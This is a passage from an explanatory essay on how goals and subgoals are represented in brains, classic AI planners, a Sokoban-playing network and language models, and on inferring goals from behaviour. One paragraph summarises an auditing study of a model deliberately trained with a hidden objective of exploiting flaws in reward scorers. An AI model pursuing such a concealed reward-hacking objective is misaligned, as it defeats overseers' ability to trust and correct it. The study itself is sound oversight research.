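Later researchers have applied and extended the theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses it to explain why the taste of salt affects dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, differently when an animal lacks sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*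 applies the theory to eating over long periods.

The rats in the 1995 experiment show that such adjustment isn't automatic. They were full, so the pellets would hardly have reduced their drive, but they kept performing the first action until they had tasted the pellets while full. The theory can allow for this if an animal's bodily needs determine how rewarding food is when it eats, and the animal has to learn from eating how much reward to expect. But then its present needs don't directly determine how desirable it finds food before eating it.

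People also want many things that have no obvious bodily set point, such as a complete stamp collection. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield suggest more broadly that animals track where they are and where they want to be on several dimensions of value, and try to reduce the distance. A collector who has 90 of 100 stamps could then be 10 stamps from a set point she has adopted, which would explain why a stamp she lacks is desirable and a second copy of one she has is not.

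It doesn't explain why she wants a complete collection. The bodily theory can partly explain why an animal wants water, since animals with badly wrong set points would have died. But this explains how the set points arose, not what makes being near them desirable to the animal. A thermostat also reduces the distance to a target. On Schroeder's theory of desire, the animal wants water because its learning mechanism treats water as a reward, and the formula would describe when that happens. Someone who thinks desire is a feeling could accept the same formula and say it describes when drinking feels good.

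### Whether the brain computes value

Economists represent a choice between different kinds of things, such as a meal and a concert, as a comparison on a single scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that if brains work the same way, we should be able to find brain activity that represents value on that scale for any kind of option.

Much of the evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, the experimenter infers that grape is worth three times as much per drop, and then looks for neurons whose activity varies with these values. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, encode the value of a juice on offer, the juice the monkey chooses, and the value of the chosen juice. *Theory Change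 in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in this region that respond less to the smell of a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of it. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that the same regions in people respond to money, tastes, smells and attractive faces, but questions whether all values share a common scale.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against this interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They accept that the activity of many neurons goes up and down with value. But experimenters calculate value from the animal's choices, so anything that influences those choices, or results from them, may go up and down with it too. For example, a monkey about to get its favourite juice may be more alert, so a neuron that tracks alertness would look like one that tracks value.

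Hayden and Niv propose that brains may learn directly what to do, without first calculating what each option is worth. An animal could learn "take grape unless there is much more apple" by adjusting a tendency to choose. They also note that people make many decisions using simple rules that don't require comparing values, such as picking the familiar brand.

Defenders of value signals can answer with experiments that interfere with the brain. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt a monkey's choices, which shows that activity in this region influences them. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue that the region also helps compare the options.

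Other interventions give less support. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off one part of the region left choices unchanged, and that neurons there often don't encode value independently of other information. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that earlier studies that damaged or switched off the region produced conflicting results, and that several other regions also contain value signals. A defender can reply that other regions may take over when one is switched off, which would explain the failures but also makes the theory harder to test. Even a successful intervention shows only that a region matters for choice, which would also be true if the region stored tendencies to act rather than values.

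Devaluation experiments show that a rat's lever pressing can depend on what it knows about the food, which is evidence against the idea that animals learn only tendencies to act. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* (Miranda, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both planning and stored values in the prefrontal cortex and striatum of macaques, which suggests that a brain may evaluate in more than one way.

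But a rat doesn't need a common scale of value to stop working for food that disgusts it. It only has to remember which food the lever brings and be put off by that food. Hayden and Niv deny that brains normally use numerical values on a common scale, and a devaluation test with one food can't show that brains do. A better test would make an animal choose between very different goods, such as water and company, in combinations it had never met. If these choices could be predicted from its choices in simpler cases, a common scale would explain them more easily than a separate tendency for each pair of goods, although simple rules might produce the same choices.

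## Artificial systems whose workings can be read

Anyone who can read a computer program's code can check whether it assigns values to its options, whereas neuroscientists have to infer this about an animal from its brain activity. Some programs pursue subgoals without assigning them a number for desirability, and others calculate that number by a rule that a programmer wrote. Nobody wrote such a rule for a trained neural network, so researchers have to look for one.

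### Subgoals without numbers

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. The program compares the present state with the goal state, finds a difference between them, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, and the program repeats the procedure on that subgoal.

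Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school:

| Goal | Difference | Action | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The son is at nursery school | distance | drive him there | the car won't start |
| The car starts | flat battery | get a garage to fit a new one | the garage doesn't know |
| The garage knows | no message sent | telephone | none |

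The father can make the phone call directly, so the chain of subgoals ends there. He then works back up the table until his son is at nursery school. Each subgoal is there only because of the goal above it, but the table doesn't show how much he wants any of them. GPS ranked differences by how hard they were to remove, not by how much removing them was worth.

Hierarchical task planners, which came later, start with a task and a library of methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. For example, a method for travelling to a distant city might be to buy a ticket, get to the airport, fly, and get from the other airport to the hotel. The planner breaks down each part until only primitive actions remain. GPS chooses an action because of the difference it removes, but a task planner may have no information about why a traveller needs to be at the airport, because the programmer, who knew the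 reason, wrote down only the method.

These programs show that an agent can break a goal into subgoals without rating how desirable each one is. Linking each subgoal to its parent goal is enough as long as the agent can achieve all its goals. But if the father must also be at work by nine and can't do both, he can't use the table to decide which goal to give up. Many later planners compare plans by the resources they use, but finding the plan that uses the least for each goal doesn't determine which goal matters more.

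*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated home with seven weighted values, including bodily security and "stewardship", which covers looking after the home. A language model proposes subgoals that should produce the largest weighted gain in these values, and a separate, conventional planner then finds the actions to achieve them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eating would raise bodily security by 4 and tidying would raise stewardship by 9. An agent that gives security a weight of 3 and stewardship a weight of 1 should eat, since 12 is more than 9. With weights of 1 and 2, it should tidy, since 18 is more than 4. Once the agent has chosen a subgoal such as a full cup, the planner computes that the agent must turn on the tap. The language model is instructed to leave such intermediate steps out of its list of subgoals, so the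 agent turns on the tap without giving that step a value of its own.

The weights are easy to read, but the language model estimates the gains and makes the trade-off, and its reasoning is much harder to inspect than a sum.

### Rules that pay one another

In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland proposed the *bucket brigade*, a way to pass a quantity called strength back through a chain of rules. When several rules apply to the same situation, each bids a fraction of its strength, and rules with higher bids are more likely to act. A rule that acts transfers the amount it bid to the rule that set up the situation. The last rule in the chain does the same, but it also receives the reward from outside.

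Suppose that three rules always act in order, that each bids a tenth of its strength, and that the last one earns a reward of 10. All the strengths start at 0. After one run, the last rule has a strength of 10. In the second run it gives 1 to the middle rule and earns another 10, which leaves it with 19. The first rule receives nothing until the third run, when it gets 0.1 from the middle rule. All three strengths keep rising toward 100, the level at which each rule gives away as much as it receives.

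No rule contains information about the reward or the rest of the chain. Value moves backward one rule at a time, much as it does in Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the corridor example. In this simple version, though, distance from the reward doesn't reduce a rule's final strength.

If the reward then stops, the last rule weakens first. After ten runs without reward, the strengths of the first, second and third rules are about 93, 74 and 35. The first rule is nearly as strong as before, although it no longer leads to reward. Someone who knew only these strengths might conclude that the first step was the system's real goal.

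### Desire as a kind of belief: NARS

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, calculates the desirability of events with the same logic it uses for beliefs. Wang designed it to work without ever having enough knowledge, time or memory to be sure of its conclusions.

NARS represents its support for a belief with two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of the evidence that is in favour, and *confidence* is w/(w + 1), where w is the number of pieces of evidence, so it approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. For example, four pieces of evidence in favour give (1, 0.8), and one piece against gives (0, 0.5). In *NAL-Examples*, Wang (2012) combines these into (0.8, 0.83), which he calls *revision*, because four of the five pieces are in favour and 5/6 is about 0.83.

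An event S also has a *desire-value*, which *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines as the truth-value of the statement "S is desired". *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang's course notes, explains it as the extent to which S implies a "virtual" desired event, D. One can think of D as "things are as the system wants them". "Tea is desirable" then means that tea leads to D.

This definition gives a rule for subgoals. If hot water leads to tea, and tea leads to D, then hot water leads to D. This is the ordinary rule of deduction, which *A General Theory of Intelligence* also gives for beliefs. Wang's logic calculates the two numbers for the conclusion from those of the premises:

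frequency = f₁ × f₂

confidence = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

(Some versions of NARS calculate the confidence of a derived goal slightly differently.)

Suppose an owner gives NARS the goal of making tea, with a desire-value of (1, 0.9). Its belief that hot water leads to tea has a truth-value of (0.9, 0.9), so hot water gets a frequency of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Its belief that switching on the kettle leads to hot water has a truth-value of (0.8, 0.9), so switching on the kettle gets a frequency of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a confidence of 0.72 × 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.47.

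Frequency falls along the chain just as desirability does when Yudkowsky multiplies it by probabilities. Confidence falls faster, because each step relies on another uncertain belief. Two subgoals in NARS can therefore have the same frequency even though the evidence for one is much better.

### Weighing several goals before acting

NARS uses a new subgoal to revise the desire-value of the corresponding event, and pursues the event only if that value becomes high enough. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that if the system acted on each new subgoal at once, it might start working toward one goal and then detect that it had ruined a more important one.

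Suppose the owner then says not to switch on the kettle. NARS records this as one piece of evidence against doing so, (0, 0.5), and revision changes the desire-value of switching it on from (0.72, 0.47) to (0.34, 0.65). NARS then learns that the owner also wants a hot-water bottle, and it derives a desire-value of (1, 0.81) for switching on the kettle as a means to that. Revision raises the overall desire-value to (0.80, 0.86).

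To make a decision, the system has to reduce each of these pairs to a yes or no. Wang's logic combines frequency (f) and confidence (c) into one number with the formula c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5. This gives 0.60 when tea is the only consideration, 0.40 after the owner's objection, and 0.76 once the hot-water bottle is included. If the threshold for acting were 0.7, NARS would switch on the kettle only in the last case. *NARS as an AGI*, an earlier version of Wang's notes, says the decision rule also checks other factors.

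NARS adds together the evidence for two values only if it comes from separate sources. Otherwise, it keeps the value with higher confidence. This prevents a reason from counting twice when it reaches the same event by two routes.

A weakness of this method is that the amount of evidence for wanting something isn't the same as how much it matters. Someone can be certain that she slightly prefers tea to coffee, and unsure whether a strange noise means her house is on fire. She should still investigate the noise before making tea. NARS could represent the importance of the house by giving the goal of protecting it a very high confidence, equivalent to thousands of pieces of evidence, but the same number would then have to represent both importance and certainty.

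Wang's definition is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that desirability should behave like a prediction of intrinsic utility, and it leaves the same gap. NARS can calculate why hot water is desirable, but it gets the desire-value of tea from its owner. NARS pursues tea because its decision rule uses the number attached to the sentence "tea is desired", not simply because that sentence is true. If a programmer connected the rule to some other number, NARS would still believe that tea was desired but would not act on that belief.

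### Subgoals that outlive their parents

If the owner decides against both the tea and the hot-water bottle, switching on the kettle immediately becomes pointless in a system like Yudkowsky's. NARS processes a derived goal independently of its parent, so it may keep the goal of switching on the kettle. A psychologist who tested NARS the way rats are tested might conclude that it had formed a habit, even though it had never switched on a kettle before.

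*A General Theory of Intelligence* calls this *goal alienation* and treats it as a general form of what the psychologist Gordon Allport called "functional autonomy" in 1937. Wang gives two main reasons for allowing it. A system with limited memory can't always keep track of where each goal came from. And a subgoal may still be useful after its original parent goal is gone, because other goals need it now or will later. He suggests that people first used art and games as means to other ends, and came to enjoy them for their own sake in this way.

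Wang accepts that alienation is also dangerous, since a derived goal can end up preventing what it was meant to achieve. He therefore doubts that good original goals are enough to make an AI safe. What the system learns matters too, because each derived goal comes from a belief as well as a parent goal. A designer could prevent alienation by allowing only subgoals that the system can prove consistent with its original goals, but Wang argues that this would leave the system as unintelligent as a conventional computer.

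That conclusion is too strong, because a system can discard subgoals without proving anything about them. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) adopts Wang's assumption that knowledge and resources are always insufficient, but the system it describes, AERA, cancels the subgoals of any goal that has succeeded or failed. AERA therefore has to keep a record of which goal each subgoal serves, and it may have to derive the same subgoal again later. Wang could fairly reply that a much larger system couldn't keep such records. But that would be a claim about the resources a system needs, which someone could measure, and not about what intelligence is.

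### Rating a subgoal and rewarding it

Before AERA commits to a subgoal, it simulates the results of achieving it and checks whether they would interfere with other goals. If two goals conflict, AERA chooses the one with the higher "expected value".

In AERA, Nivel and colleagues calculate a goal's expected value by multiplying its urgency by the likelihood of reaching it. The likelihood depends on the reliability of the system's models, which are learned rules about what leads to what. A model's reliability is its number of correct predictions divided by one more than its total number of predictions. For example, a model that has been right 9 times out of 10 has a reliability of 9/11, and one that has been right 4 times out of 4 has a reliability of 4/5. A subgoal that depends on both has a likelihood of about 0.65, the product of the two. If its urgency is 0.75, its expected value is about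 0.49. AERA lowers this figure if it predicts that the goal will come about some other way. The writer needed the same correction when his editor was going to make the same cuts.

This calculation has no separate term for how much a goal matters. If saving a life and finding a parking space had the same deadline and the same chance of success, they would have the same expected value. A programmer can partly work around this by setting the "likelihood" of the top-level goals to reflect their importance, since that number affects every subgoal below them, but the number would then no longer be a likelihood.

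A game-playing program called EMPA gives its subgoals an explicit reward instead. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes how EMPA learns the rules of a simple video game and then searches for a winning plan. It scores each imagined state by adding three rewards: one for winning, one for progress toward winning, and a smaller one for being close to the next piece of progress.

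Suppose a player wins by collecting four diamonds. The reward for progress is 100 divided by the number of diamonds left, so it is 25 at the start, about 33 after the first diamond, 50 after the second and 100 after the third. The reward for closeness is minus the distance to the nearest diamond, divided by the square of the number of diamonds left. With four diamonds left and the nearest one 8 squares away, this is −8/16 = −0.5.

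These rewards guide the search, but they don't correctly measure what a diamond is worth as a means. The first diamond earns the same reward even if taking it blocks the way to the others. When a game is changing quickly, EMPA uses a short-term mode in which it accepts any plan that makes this kind of progress. It could then make the same mistake as the robot that left the room by the nearest door.

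The rewards are still very useful. When Tsividis and colleagues removed the rewards for progress or closeness, EMPA failed to complete even one level of some games, because it rarely found a long sequence of steps with no reward until the end. The full program's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of 90 games, but it did badly on two games, solving a level in fewer than three of its ten runs. One of them was Sokoban, a puzzle in which apparent progress can make the solution impossible.

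### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied neural networks that learned to play by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game or instructions to form subgoals. The networks keep a set of internal numbers for each square and update them several times before every move.

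In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted one network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal numbers. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before committing to a move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network was planning. They trained *linear probes*, formulas that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the visible board, so they weren't just computing the solution themselves.

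Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. When an obvious route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. Making the agent stand still for the first five steps gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and the routes became more accurate over those rounds.

To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's internal numbers so that squares on the short route represented "never" and a square at the start of the long route represented the direction of that route. When they changed the representation of the agent's own route, it took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they changed, compared with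 28 to 34 per cent for random changes of about the same size. When they changed the representation of a box's route, they succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how a network of this type builds its routes. They didn't need probes, because some of the network's 96 *channels* represent a direction. Each channel holds one number for every square, and a high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that the network will push a box right from that square. They identified 59 "path channels" that together hold the plan. Preventing these from carrying information from one move to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and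 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network starts a route by activating squares next to boxes and targets. Learned connections then extend the route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a box could reach the target with a push to the right, the network activates "right" on the square before the target, then on the square before that. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

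Understanding the mechanism also let them change what the network could do. The network had learned on 10-by-10 boards. Making the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong helped it keep longer routes stable, and it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of connection in four other networks they had trained separately.

So a step in this network depends on the target, as inheritance requires. The target starts the route, the route spreads back to the box, and changing the route changes the move. But the network can't give up its final goal by changing a belief, because it pursues targets through learned connections that start a route at anything that looks like a target.

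### Two candidates for desirability

The numbers in the path channels behave in some ways like the values in the corridor. They spread backward from a target, fall at obstacles, and determine which of the competing moves the network makes. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare them to a value function. They also argue that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning.

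But a true value function would also depend on how far away the reward is. Each step in Sokoban carries a penalty of 0.1, so a long route should be worth less than a short one. The path channels don't represent this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and that route then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

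The network also produces an estimate of its future reward, which the training process uses to judge whether its moves turned out better than expected. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably calculates this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. The network doesn't use the estimate to choose its next move during play.

In the Sokoban network, the path channels are the better candidate for desirability if the word means the quantity an agent uses to rank its options, even though they ignore the length of the route. If it means a prediction of reward, the separate estimate is better, even though the agent would make the same next move without it. In Yudkowsky's design, the agent uses one quantity both to rank its options and to predict reward, but the Sokoban network shows that a system can successfully pursue a distant goal without such a quantity.

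### Goals and values in language models

A language model must represent many people's goals to predict what they will write, so finding a goal inside it doesn't show that the model is pursuing that goal.

Some of the clearest evidence that a goal guides a language model's output comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible final words. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a different, sensible line ending in "green".

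The final word therefore works as a goal for the line, and the earlier words are steps toward it. This goal lasts only one line, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly the model favors the rhyme compared with anything else. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an explanation based on a network's connections applies to every input.

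Another study looked for expected value. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Can Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B, a model made by Meta, simple tasks with rewards. They found internal signals that closely matched the *temporal difference error*, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than expected:

reward + γ × (value of the next state) − (value of the present state)

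If an agent in the corridor still values B at 0 but already values C at 1, stepping from B to C gives an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Q-learning uses this error to pass value back from C to B. Changing the signals in Llama also changed its later estimates of value, so the signals were part of the calculation.

Under Schroeder's learning theory of desire, a signal like this might be evidence that Llama wants the reward. But Llama had learned only to continue text. It could calculate what a step was worth to the player in the task without caring about the reward, as a chess commentator can work out which move is best for White without wanting White to win.

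To look for a more general scale of value, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues calculated utilities from language models' choices between pairs of outcomes (*Utility Engineering*, 2025). Linear probes could predict those utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so better in larger models. But Hayden and Niv's objection to value signals in the brain applies here too, since the probes may be detecting how pleasant or popular an outcome is rather than its value. (Whether such stated choices reveal a goal system is covered in "What behaviour alone can tell about a goal system".)

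Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic systems that score language models' answers, so they knew in advance what it was supposed to be pursuing. They then asked four teams to discover its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal activity and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it did not. Inspection can therefore help people find an objective that a model doesn't reveal in conversation. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much they could have learned from the model's internal workings alone.

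### When a decoded goal is only a description

Rolf and Asada (2014) give a mathematical reason for caution in *Where do goals come from?* They argue that rewards or values determine what an agent desires, and that goals only describe it at a higher level. They prove that any reward function can be rewritten as a combination of a goal, a measure of how close each action's result comes to that goal, and some terms for the situation and the action.

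For example, suppose that a simple agent gets a reward of 1 for drinking when thirsty or eating when hungry, and 0 otherwise. Give thirst a "goal" of 0 and hunger a goal of 1, and give drinking a "result" of 0 and eating a result of 1. The reward is then exactly

1 − (goal − result)²

The agent may contain only a table of four rewards. The formula describes the agent perfectly, and a researcher who used a probe to look for the goal would probably find it, because the goal is just another way of recording whether the agent is thirsty or hungry.

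The Sokoban experiments rule out this possibility for the routes, because changing a route changed what the agent did. A quantity that supposedly represents desirability needs a more specific test. Suppose a researcher finds a number in a language model that seems to represent how desirable the success of a user's experiment is to the model. If raising the number only makes the model write more enthusiastically, the number may represent enthusiasm. If it represents desirability, raising it should also make the model more likely to check the data, look for a missing file or ask for help, but only when the model predicts that these steps would help the experiment succeed.

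## What behaviour alone can tell about a goal system

Often nobody can look inside a system, or knows what to look for there, so its behaviour is the only evidence of its goals. The adding machine in Yudkowsky's 2001 text turned 62, 63 and 65 into 67. After the first number, an observer can't conclude much, because the machine may add 5 to everything. After all three, 67 looks like a goal, because the machine added a different amount each time to reach it, and the observer can predict that it will add 3 to 64.

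Behaviour is goal-oriented in this sense only if it varies with the circumstances. Yudkowsky imagines an early organism, a "blob", swimming in random directions. It often finds more food because it leaves its crowded relatives behind, but it would swim into a volcanic vent just as readily. A later blob that turns away from water above 83 degrees is goal-oriented, since it behaves differently in hot and cool water.

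The observer's theory fails at 61 because the machine was using separate reflexes. The reflexes would also show if a different number became useful. Yudkowsky notes that if 68 became the best number for survival, the reflexes would change one at a time over many generations. For a long time, the machine's descendants would turn some numbers into 67 and others into 68. A machine that subtracted would need only one change. Behaviour can therefore also provide evidence about the mechanism, but mainly when the system goes wrong.

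### The knowledge level and the intentional stance

Allen Newell, one of the designers of the General Problem Solver, gave this kind of prediction a general form in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). An engineer can describe a computer by its circuits or by its program. Newell added a higher level of description that includes only the system's goals, possible actions and knowledge. At this level, the one rule is that if the system knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it chooses that action. Suppose a man wants to catch the 8:15 train and has just read that it leaves from platform 2. A colleague can predict that he will go to platform 2 without knowing how his brain stores the number.

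This description leaves out how a system stores its knowledge and how long the system takes to use it. A chess player who knows the rules of chess knows, in Newell's sense, everything that follows from them, so the description predicts perfect play. The description also doesn't determine what a system will do when several actions lead to its goals or when its goals conflict. Newell accepted that predictions at this level would often be incomplete.

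The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended a similar strategy, the *intentional stance*. An observer works out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted this with the *physical stance*, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which predicts it from what a thing is built to do. Someone who expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven is taking the design stance.

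In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. On this view, desirability is a pattern in what a system does, and nothing inside the system needs to correspond to it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes this to mean, roughly, that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent. Dennett himself thought the patterns were objective, although an observer has to take the intentional stance to see them.

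Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that too many things would qualify, using a lectern as his example. If we supposed that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we would correctly predict that it will stay where it is. Dennett replied that the lectern doesn't qualify because we already knew that lecterns stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't help us predict what it will do.

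*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three more of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a curve, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near this temperature" and "if it's too cold, turn on the heating" are about equally simple. For the game-playing computer, the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

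Dennett's reply seems to make desire depend on the observer's ignorance, because a being that could calculate the path of every atom wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict people either. Dennett answered that such a being would still have no explanation of why different movements lead to the same result. A man who wants to buy shares may phone his broker, send a letter or walk to the office, and all three lead to the same purchase. The same kind of convergence made 67 look like the adding machine's goal.

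Other researchers accept that a thermostat behaves in some ways as if it were an agent but deny that it is one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that simple systems are worth studying as if they were agents, even if these sceptics are right. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that we can generally interpret a given system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether we can in principle tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

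### A gate on the way to the lawn

Even when a system clearly has goals, an observer may be unable to tell which of them it pursues for their own sake. Suppose a robot mower leaves its shed every morning, goes to a gate, and goes through the gate to the lawn. Each move costs it 1. Its maker could have produced this behaviour with any of these rewards:

| Mower | Reward | Ordinary day | Gate locked | Shortcut from shed to lawn |
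| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawn mower | 10 for reaching the lawn | goes through the gate | stays in the shed | takes the shortcut |
| Deposit mower | 10 for reaching the lawn, plus a deposit of 10 at the gate, which it pays back on leaving or at nightfall | goes through the gate | stays in the shed | takes the shortcut |
| Gate mower | 5 for its first visit to the gate each day and 5 for reaching the lawn | goes through the gate | goes to the gate | still uses the gate |

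On an ordinary day, the mowers behave the same way and each earns a total of 8. The deposit is a kind of shaping bonus that leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it makes the deposit mower's record of rewards misleading. The mower gains 9 at the gate and then loses 1 on the way to the lawn, so someone who saw only those numbers would think it wanted to reach the gate.

Suppose someone locks the gate, so the mowers can reach it but not pass through. The lawn mower would lose 1 by going there and gain nothing, so it stays in the shed. The deposit mower would gain 10 at the gate but lose it again at nightfall, so it also stays. The gate mower goes, because it still gains 5 at the gate and loses only 1 for the move. Leaving the gate unlocked and adding a direct path to the lawn that takes one move also distinguishes the gate mower from the other two. The lawn and deposit mowers take the path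 and earn 9 instead of 8. The gate mower would earn only 4 that way, so it keeps using the gate.

These tests show which mower values the gate for its own sake, but they can't distinguish the lawn mower from the deposit mower. No change to the garden would distinguish them, because a shaping bonus leaves the best behaviour the same in every layout. So it seems reasonable to say that these two mowers have the same goal and differ only in how they count reward along the way.

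*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer can fully determine the reward only by knowing the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments.

Psychologists use the same two tests when they spoil a rat's food or give it the food without making it press a lever. Ward and colleagues proposed a similar behavioural definition of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently once the outcome no longer depended on its action. The definition works only if the agent adapts well to such changes.

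Real agents often don't choose actions by their value. A mower with a fixed habit would drive to the locked gate without valuing it at all, just as some rats press a lever for food they would refuse to eat. Going to the gate is evidence of a final goal only if the mower has registered that the gate is locked. A mower can also have the gate as a final goal and not go there. If the gate were worth only 0.5 to it, it would stay in the shed, because the move would take away more value than that.

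### Sex and contraception

For most of human history, an observer would have found it hard to tell whether people wanted sex for its own sake or as a means to having children, because sex so often led to children. People who use contraception know that sex is very unlikely to lead to a child, and they have sex anyway. Habit or a false belief can't explain this, since they have deliberately acted to prevent pregnancy.

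Sperm banks, like the shortcut to the lawn, provide the opposite test. They give a man the chance to have many children without sex and with little effort. If reproduction were most men's final goal, far more men would donate.

Yudkowsky explains the result by the order in which human abilities evolved. Most of the human goal system developed before deliberate reasoning, so natural selection tended to produce an independent drive for each behaviour that helped survival or reproduction. An animal that can't work out that sex leads to babies can't want sex as a means to having them, so it needs a separate drive for sex, which people have inherited.

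The contraception example shows only that people don't want sex merely as a means to having children. They may still want it as a means to pleasure or closeness, and an observer would have to break each of those links separately to find out. The example also doesn't show that people never want sex as a means to having children. A couple trying for a baby may choose the days by a calendar, and on those days sex is partly a means to having a child.

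### Bad at winning or good at losing

Each of these tests assumes that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption. In their model, an observer sees only the agent's actions, which a reward and a *planner* produce together. The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including mistaken ones.

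Suppose a man loses nearly every game of chess he plays. He may want to win but be bad at chess, or he may want to lose and be very good at it. He may also want to make exactly the moves he makes, in which case he is perfectly rational. For any goal, some planner would turn it into the moves we saw.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't settle the matter by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the same data. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the man's moves. "He wants to make these moves and does so perfectly" contains that information and hardly anything else, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation most of us would accept, that he wants to win but overlooks threats, can't be much simpler.

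Watching him in new situations doesn't settle whether he is losing on purpose, because a man who is good at losing will also lose on a different board. If we offered him £1,000 to win and he suddenly played well, we would conclude that he had been losing on purpose, but that conclusion assumes that he wants the money. We make many such assumptions in ordinary life, for example that people dislike pain and don't systematically do the opposite of what they want. These assumptions are usually safe with other people, but less safe with an unfamiliar animal or machine.

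Looking inside a system helps with only part of this problem. If we found that the man considered just two moves ahead, we could explain many of his mistakes. But when a program maximizes the number of wins, it does the same calculation as when it minimizes that number multiplied by −1, so inspecting the program can't tell us which is its real goal.

### Steps that serve almost any end

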